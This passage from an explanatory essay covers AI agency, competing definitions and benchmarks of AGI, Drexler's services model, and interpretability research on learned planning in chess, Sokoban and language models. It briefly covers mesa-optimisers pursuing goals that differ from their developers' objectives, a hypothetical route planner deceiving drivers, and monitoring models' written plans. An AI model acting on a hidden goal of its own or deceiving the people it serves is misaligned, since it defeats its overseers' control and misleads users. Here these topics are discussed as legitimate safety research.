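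That reasoning is less convincing for a chatbot. Its parameters are frozen during a conversation, but if a user tells it that the button marked "delete" now saves the file, it may choose a different button. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when someone explains a change to them. A chatbot that adapted this way reliably, and only when its choice made a difference, would have a good claim to count as an agent by their definition.

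| System | Does a goal explain it better than a rule? | Does it adapt because of its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About equal | No, unless its designers count as part of it |
| Route planner | Yes, on a large map | No |
| Chatbot | Depends on the goals considered and the amount of text | Possibly, if it learns of the effects in conversation |

The chatbot's entry in the middle column is uncertain because a short goal such as "be helpful" predicts its exact words badly. An observer who has read only a few replies might still prefer the goal to a description with billions of parameters. As the observer reads more, the goal's errors add up until the full mechanical description becomes the better one, so the observer could reclassify the same chatbot from agent to device.

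A yes-or-no test also has practical limits. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right answer only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally and that experimenters can change each part of its world in ways the agent can respond to. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes or no with a continuous score, based on how accurately a goal predicts the system's behaviour. A score suits a chatbot better, because its behaviour may be strongly goal-directed in one task and hardly at all in another. The newer method also doesn't need a model with special variables for how each part of the world works.

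## Narrow and general intelligence

How strongly a system pursues goals is separate from how many kinds of task it can do. Most people would agree that a chess engine is narrow and an educated adult is general, but they disagree about how to measure the difference and whether improving narrow systems will eventually produce a general one. Researchers call a machine at least as general as a human an *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, though they don't agree on what it would have to do.

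### An ideal that no computer can run

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

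- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. A chess game and a maze both qualify.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
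- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

E is infinite, so its members can't all have equal weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of description halves that weight, as in the agent test by Orseau and colleagues. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

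A machine with two buttons makes a small example. The agent gets two presses, and each press of the button that currently pays earns ½. There are only three possible environments, with made-up program lengths:

- A: the left button always pays (2 bits, so a weight of ¼).
- B: the right button always pays (2 bits, ¼).
- C: the left button pays on the first press and the right button on the second (3 bits, ⅛).

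| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.3125 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0.3125 |
| Presses left, then right | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0.375 |
| Presses left, repeats if it paid, otherwise switches | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.4375 |

The last agent's score is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ½ = 0.4375. It beats the agent that presses left and then right, even though that agent is perfect in the most complex environment. Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue in the same way. It was superb at chess but could do nothing else, so their measure ranks it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. They add that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need people to rework it.

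AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the agent with the highest possible Υ. In the example, it first converts the weights into probabilities of 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. Pressing left first has a 60% chance of producing a reward. If it does, B is impossible and A is twice as likely as C, so AIXI presses left again. If it doesn't, only B remains possible, so AIXI presses right. This plan has an expected reward of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the best plan that starts with the right button. AIXI therefore acts like the agent in the last row.

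The full version does the same with every environment in E. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI plans as the route planner does, but it isn't given a map and has to work out which of infinitely many possible maps is the right one.

A high score also requires looking ahead. One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. In cycle k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Over the first two cycles, resting twice yields 3/64, while climbing and then sliding yields 1/4. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest every time. General intelligence at the ideal end of the scale therefore includes planning, though practical systems could still be broad without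 planning much.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest description means ruling out every shorter candidate, but some candidates may run forever, and no general method can tell which. Even with a complete list of K values, planning would be infeasible, since with two actions and two possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead gives about 1.1 trillion futures in a single environment. Legg and Hutter therefore offer Υ as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

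The weights are the most questionable part of that definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A technical problem is that K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But the simplest environments dominate the sum, so a few bits matter a lot. Suppose another language describes C in 1 bit and A and B in 3 bits each. The agent that presses left and then right now scores 0.625, while the one that learns stays at 0.4375. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of language can make even AIXI behave badly.

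Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well a person would do on their measure, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Most people who ask whether a machine is general are instead asking whether it can do what people can do.

### Yardsticks taken from people

A group at Google DeepMind that included Legg proposed one such standard in *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023). They rate a system's performance separately from its breadth. The performance levels are:

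| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. AlphaFold was four levels higher in performance, but that made it no closer to being general. A single scale from weak to strong AI would not show this difference.

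*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues borrow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human ability tests. They divide cognition into ten areas worth ten points each, so a score of 100 means AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, Jaan Tallinn and Yoshua Bengio, who have very different views about how close AGI is.

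| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

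Most strikingly, both models scored zero on storing memories. Neither could recall what the user talked about yesterday, one of the sample tasks, because its parameters stay fixed between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers hide this gap with "capability contortions", such as pasting an entire codebase into the prompt so that the model doesn't need to remember it. They expect such workarounds to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

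The total is less informative than the ten separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also questions the simple average. GPT-5 gets zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

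The test's list of areas has the advantage of coming from earlier psychology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can therefore drop an awkward area after seeing a model's results without openly revising the definition. It also notes that the test measures coverage of known areas rather than the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and that it leaves out autonomous action. An oracle that only answered questions could in principle score 100.

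The scores are now old, and in August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small game-like environments with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, so it is a practical test similar to the two-button machine. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested 458 people and wrote in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, in April 2026, "We do not yet have AGI." The best systems at the time did very badly, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to the foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

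Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, and GPT-6.2 at 100% with the setup that preserves hidden reasoning (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

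Astra's two scores came from the same parameters, so the gap between them supports Hendrycks and colleagues' emphasis on memory. It also weakens their claim that workarounds only create an illusion of generality, because in these environments keeping the model's earlier reasoning available was enough to close almost the whole gap.

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score on its benchmark as proof of AGI because the benchmark's environments are bounded and deterministic, R&D World reports. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was also impressed, but expected the model to have plenty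 of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra's other results are uneven. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on a test of automating business software. The gap is bigger for physical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This doesn't count against AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which excludes physical skills, but it would rule out AGI under a definition that required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The choice of definition has practical consequences, since the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants rules on AI to depend partly on how general a system is.

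### Whether narrow systems lead to general ones

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that people in the field kept assuming their programs lay on a continuum ending in human-level AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress towards it. He called this the *first-step fallacy*. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

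The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, where the first of four fallacies is treating progress in narrow AI as a first step toward general intelligence. Her examples of systems hailed as first steps include Deep Blue, IBM's quiz champion Watson, and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thought such progress kept stalling because the systems lacked common sense.

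Placing two systems on the same scale doesn't establish that one can be developed into the other. The monkey gets higher by climbing better trees, but it will never reach the moon that way. Similarly, Υ puts Deep Blue and AIXI on one scale, but this doesn't imply that anyone could get from one to the other by improving Deep Blue. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, describes machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in a universal AI. That is a reasonable account of the scale, but whether current methods lead along it is an engineering question.

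Dreyfus's argument seems to hold for AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that laboratories had worked out. It takes in a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of the atoms. A version with half the errors would be better only at predicting structures. To make it translate French, engineers would have to replace its inputs, outputs and training data, which amounts to building a different system. Chess engines also improved for decades without gaining other abilities.

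Language models have a different history because their training task was broad from the start. A network that predicts the next word of any text trains on law, cooking and Python at the same time, and features that help with one subject can help with another. GPT-2 could attempt a very wide range of tasks, though it did nearly all of them badly. Developers then used larger networks, more data and reinforcement learning, and performance rose across most of that range. This progress started from a weak general system, and strong narrow systems such as Deep Blue contributed much less to it.

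This also makes Mitchell's inclusion of GPT-3 look like a mistake in hindsight, although it was a fair warning in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens when somebody drops a glass bottle on concrete. Dreyfus might have replied that a system can answer a question about a bottle without knowing how to handle one, and the robots' 12% gives that some support. But his general point was that the inference is bad, which can be so even when its conclusion turns out to be true.

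The most dramatic example of range within one subject came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026).

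AlphaFold took specialists years of work to solve one very important problem. In this batch, moving to the next problem usually took only a new prompt. But mathematics is a single field with unusually clear standards of success, so the batch alone doesn't show human-like breadth. Astra is better evidence of that, because it is a single model that can do research-level mathematics, operate a computer and learn the rules of strange games. Genewein and colleagues expect such work to become cheap even if the best models stop improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars would cost about a quarter of a million within six years.

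Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, took a more radical position in a 2025 paper and called AGI an illusion. He argued, in part, that no machine's intelligence could be unlimited. That is true of any machine anyone could build, as the impossibility of running AIXI shows. But the definitions by Morris and by Hendrycks and their colleagues only require about as much breadth as a person has, which is also limited.

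### Drexler's alternative: many services

Even if general ability is possible, it might not need a general agent. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues this in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objects that studies of advanced AI usually imagine a mind pursuing goals, a picture borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. He prefers to start from how companies develop software and what they use it for. Companies develop products that perform tasks, and he calls these products *services*.

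In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), general ability belongs to the whole collection of services, one of which develops new services. Suppose a hospital needs to translate medical notes from Basque into Korean and no such translator exists. A development service gathers examples, trains a system, tests it and hands it over. The collection can now do something it couldn't do before, yet no single part can do everything, and no part has rewritten itself. Drexler defines general intelligence as this ability to produce any capability on demand.

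Drexler applies the same idea to the fear that an AI might improve itself at an explosive rate. AI research consists of tasks such as designing networks, running experiments and checking results. As developers automate more of them, progress could accelerate without an agent running the process. People could still choose the goals and monitor the results without slowing the basic research. This research could also produce general agents, but Drexler thinks they would offer "no compelling value" over the services, and that by the time anybody could easily build one, people would already have very powerful AI to help control it.

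Drexler allows individual services to have broad knowledge because he defines their limits by task. A good translator may need to know a great deal about medicine, law and human relationships, and he thinks a system can know all this and still do nothing except translate.

Drexler also addresses the earlier worry that a route planner might invent a flood to steer drivers. He would have the planner score each route as if the driver will take it, so lying to the driver would not improve the score. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, and he thinks the services would bring many other risks, including helping malicious people and making dangerous agents easier to build.

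The main objections concern whether services could keep up with a general agent. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) gives the example of running a company. A developer can train a translation system on millions of examples, but the results of a chief executive's decisions take years to appear, and there are far too few cases to learn from. People manage the job by applying skills learned elsewhere. Ngo expects AI to master such jobs in the same way, which would favour a system that generalises rather than a set of systems trained on separate tasks. Drexler could reply that a company is already a collection of services, with departments for law, finance and design. But somebody still has to combine their advice, and that task has the least training data.

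Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report in 2019, thought AI would plausibly develop as services at first, but he had doubts about the longer run. In machine learning, a single system trained as a whole has often worked better than separately designed parts joined together, so integrated agents might eventually outcompete the services.

On the central technical question, Ngo and Shah came closer than Drexler to describing what developers later built. Drexler expected that broad capabilities would be "best built by composing well-focused competencies", but companies built their broadest systems by training one large network on almost everything. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold remain valuable, but developers did not build GPT-6 Astra by combining them.

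Drexler was more accurate about how people would use AI. Companies sell a general model as a translator, a tutor or a programming assistant, and for most customers it performs one bounded task at a time. Training and use are largely separate, as he said they could be. Developers also automate AI research task by task. But they have added software that lets these models act over long periods, which makes them more like the agents he thought would offer little extra value.

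The boundaries of these services are weaker than the ones he had in mind. AlphaFold can't write a computer virus, because it has no way to represent one. But a translation service that runs on a general model stays within its task only because of its instructions, training and the permissions its developer has set. A customer who asks it for a working program may well get one.

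## Search that arises inside trained networks

OpenAI's engineers wrote the procedure that trained GPT-6 Astra, but gradient descent produced the calculations the finished network performs. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether it searches for plans.

### What training can find

Training is a search through parameter settings, and the settings it finds can do the same job in very different ways. A network trained to play tic-tac-toe might work as a lookup table that stores a move for every position. It might combine rules of thumb, such as taking the centre and blocking any row the opponent is about to complete. Or it might try each legal move, work out the replies, and pick the move with the best outcome. All three could play perfectly, but only the last one searches during the game.

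*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for search inside trained networks. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself doesn't search for anything. This definition is based on how a system works inside, whereas the agent tests by Orseau and Kenton and their colleagues are based on how a system behaves.

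Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the *base optimiser*. If it produces a network that also searches, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*. The term describes the whole network as running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it. The base objective is the loss or reward that the programmers chose. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to score its options. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, and training keeps any version that gives good results on the training examples.

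Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, though only as an analogy that they don't expect to hold in detail. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, respond in fixed ways that evolution shaped. Humans have brains that plan, and they use them to pursue their own aims, which may include having no children.

When researchers report that a network plans, they may be claiming any of the following:

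- Look-ahead: the network represents later moves and uses them to choose the next one.
- Comparison: it works out more than one option and picks between them.
- Generality: it uses the same search procedure in many different domains.
- A goal of its own: it scores options by an objective that differs from the one its developers trained it on.

A network could look ahead along one line of moves without comparing it with any other. It could also compare lines of moves in one game but be unable to search outside that game.

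### Why training might favour a planner

In 2019 there were no clear examples of mesa-optimisers to study, so Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory. Their main argument is that planning pays off when a network faces many different situations. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where one bit of work halves the number of remaining candidates. In their simplest model, the work that goes into each situation is

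(P − f(x)) / N + x

- P is the total work that training can do.
- x is the work that the network does by searching each time it runs.
- f(x) is the work that training must spend to build a network that can search that well.
- N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy.

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, but the network can spend its whole search on the situation in front of it. Take some made-up values, with P = 100 and f(x) = 10x. Training can then either spend everything on stored responses (x = 0) or spend everything on building a searcher (x = 10):

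| Number of situations | Work per situation with stored responses | Work per situation with search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

With two situations, stored responses are much better. With a hundred, search is.

The model probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because it assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Real situations overlap. In chess, for example, training has to find the rule "protect the king" only once, and the network can then use it in millions of positions. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy model with questionable assumptions.

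They give several other reasons to expect planners. One is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. A program that can solve any maze may be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training on a single maze could produce a network that solves all of them. Another is that people often plan, so a network that has to predict them may need machinery for planning, which it could reuse for its own outputs. This would apply to anything trained on human writing. Memory should help too, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a search.

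There are also reasons to expect networks to learn rules of thumb instead of search. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on each run, so it can be more efficient to do the work in advance. The more serious obstacle to search is that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly built planner may be useless. For example, a part that generates routes doesn't improve the output until another part can score them. If every intermediate version performs badly, training may never reach the finished planner, however good it would be.

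Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by training many systems on restricted tasks, which is close to Drexler's picture of separate services. Companies instead trained their broadest models on a wide range of tasks, which should favour planning, according to the argument from variety. But no theory gives the size of each effect, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions for mesa-optimisation were very poorly understood.

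### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines a network that suggests moves with a search, written by programmers, that plays out the suggestions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search. The network then has to choose a move in a single *pass*, one run from the input through its 15 layers to the output. Even so, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

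The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were more likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A player following simple rules of thumb would rarely give away the knight. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about h4 before it chooses g6.

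The first test was *activation patching*. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the run on the changed board into the run on the original board. In layer 10, doing this for the square of White's second move lowered the odds of the right answer by an average amount that would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For the most influential square in each puzzle among those with no obvious role, the average effect would lower 50% only to about 37%.

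They also traced how the information moves between squares. It travels through *attention heads*, each of which uses a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In one head, a single entry often carried information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting that entry to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, enough to turn 50% into 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. The team also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, and it predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy.

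This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because changing the network's information about a future move changed its current move. A probe alone would have shown only that the information was there. But Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network had solved, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also analyzed only the winning line. The square of Black's reply mattered less than they expected, and they weren't sure why.

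A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. In 87% the solution involves a sacrifice, and in most cases the network plays a quiet move instead. When the team repeated the 2024 experiments on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as usual.

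They suspected that the late layers favoured safe play too strongly. To test this, they shifted the numbers in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

Leela's developers train the network to match the results of the programmed search, and on these puzzles that search puts an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. The positions had probably never come up in training. The network had learned to prefer cautious moves, which work in ordinary games but throw away the win in these puzzles.

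Someone who finds a planner inside a network can't yet predict what the network will do. It's also an easy mistake to conclude from a wrong answer that the network failed to find the right one.

### Comparing routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes past walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning procedure or a model of how boxes move. They did give it some features that should make planning easier. It runs its three layers three times before every move and keeps a memory between moves. The network behaved like a planner in some ways. For example, its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it could process the starting board ten times before moving.

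Behaviour like this could still come from elaborate rules of thumb. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers trained small probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes used only the network's internal values for that one square, and did far better than probes that used the board directly. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the network start planning a promising route, drop it because something was in the way, and build a longer one. When they changed the plan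 inside the network, its moves changed too. These plans appeared at about the same point in training as the network began to benefit from extra processing.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The team identified 59 channels that store paths. In a channel for "right", for instance, a high number on a square means that the network will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

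To check this, the researchers repeatedly erased the channels' memory while letting the network recalculate whatever it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 of them, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

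1. It puts high numbers on squares next to the boxes and the targets, as the beginnings of paths.
2. Its weights extend each path a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer straight lines and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. When a path runs into one, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop. This is a form of *backtracking*.
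4. If two routes start from the same box, each one suppresses the other, and the route with the higher numbers wins.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route quickly took over, but when they cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. They found the same selection mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

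This is much closer to the route planner on the small map than to a table of memorised answers. The team trained the network only on 10 by 10 boards, but got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. Memorised solutions to the small boards would not have carried over to the larger one in this way.

There is also evidence, though less detailed, that Leela's network compares options. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though probes read the seventh with low accuracy. Networks have therefore come to compare options without anyone programming them to, most clearly in Sokoban.

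### Planning a rhyme

Language models have a much less clearly defined task than game-playing networks, and a fluent sentence doesn't show whether the model planned its ending. Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though the researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words in the middle too. They then inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break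 in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Two candidate words are a start towards comparison, but this experiment didn't show the model working out two whole lines and scoring them.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a word as planned only if the model's representation of it has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word later, which they call *forward planning*, and to choose earlier words that lead up to it, which they call *backward planning*. This test is stricter than finding a future word in a network's internal numbers, since a system that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable future but doesn't need to plan.

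Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", and it has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". They tried this on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest ones always wrote "a", and only the largest usually got "an" right. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected the smaller models' mistakes. This is backward planning over a distance of one word.

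The same models did much worse on couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme represented at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words in the middle of the second line did not prepare for the new rhyme, since the model was just as likely to reach it from the middle of its original line as from the middle of a line written after the replacement. These models represented a rhyme in advance but mostly began to use it near the end of the line.

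In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information there, adopting the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models barely responded and kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Size alone can't explain the difference, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was among those that didn't respond. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

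Other evidence is consistent with models making short plans. *What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering the internal numbers of many different models could change an upcoming rhyme or answer to a question. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Yan, Zhu and Sanborn had two models write lists of 60 random heights. The models' internal numbers predicted the next few heights fairly well, but later ones much less accurately. The predictions improved as the list grew, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a plan becoming more stable. That interpretation is doubtful, because a list that has become repetitive would also be easier to predict.

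Some language models look ahead, and a few choose words that set up what comes later. The clearest cases span a phrase or a line of verse, and they don't show that a model works out a long plan before it starts writing.

### How much planning fits in one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps of a plan a language model can work out before it writes anything. Each problem describes several roads that start from the same place, have the same number of stops, and look alike at the beginning. The model receives the links between neighbouring stops and the name of one final stop, and it has to name the first stop on the way there. To do that reliably, it must trace the right road from end to end, so the length of the roads sets the depth of the plan.

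The researchers rewarded only correct final answers and trained each model on roads of one length at a time. They counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of roads.

| Model | How it learned | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Further training on the task | 5 |
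| GPT-5.4 | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the route backwards | Further training with every step shown | 20, the most the team tried |

The move from a tiny network to GPT-4o added just two steps. Larger models coped much better with many roads than with long ones.

Much of the difficulty is in discovering the method. No model trained directly on roads of six, seven or eight stops did better than guessing, but models trained on shorter roads could later handle some with up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which small networks reached a depth of at least 15 because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones. These results match the obstacle that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. If a network's score doesn't improve until its whole method works, gradient descent has no path of small improvements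 to follow. When training includes easy problems, each extra step improves the score.

Carrying out the method is also difficult. When roads were longer than those in training, several models found the right road but output a stop partway along it, as if they had traced back from the destination and run out of steps. Such mistakes made up 95% of one small Qwen model's errors.

These limits may not apply to every problem. Xu and colleagues chose a puzzle with no shortcuts, while most real tasks contain clues that let a model skip steps. They could not train GPT-5.4 themselves, so its true limit may be higher than seven steps, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. Still, the difference between seven steps and twenty suggests that today's models need to write down their longer plans, or at least benefit greatly from doing so. Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 when it could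 keep its earlier reasoning is consistent with this. If a model has to write out its plan, people may be able to read it, and Xu and colleagues think this strengthens the case for monitoring models that way.

### Rules of thumb in arithmetic

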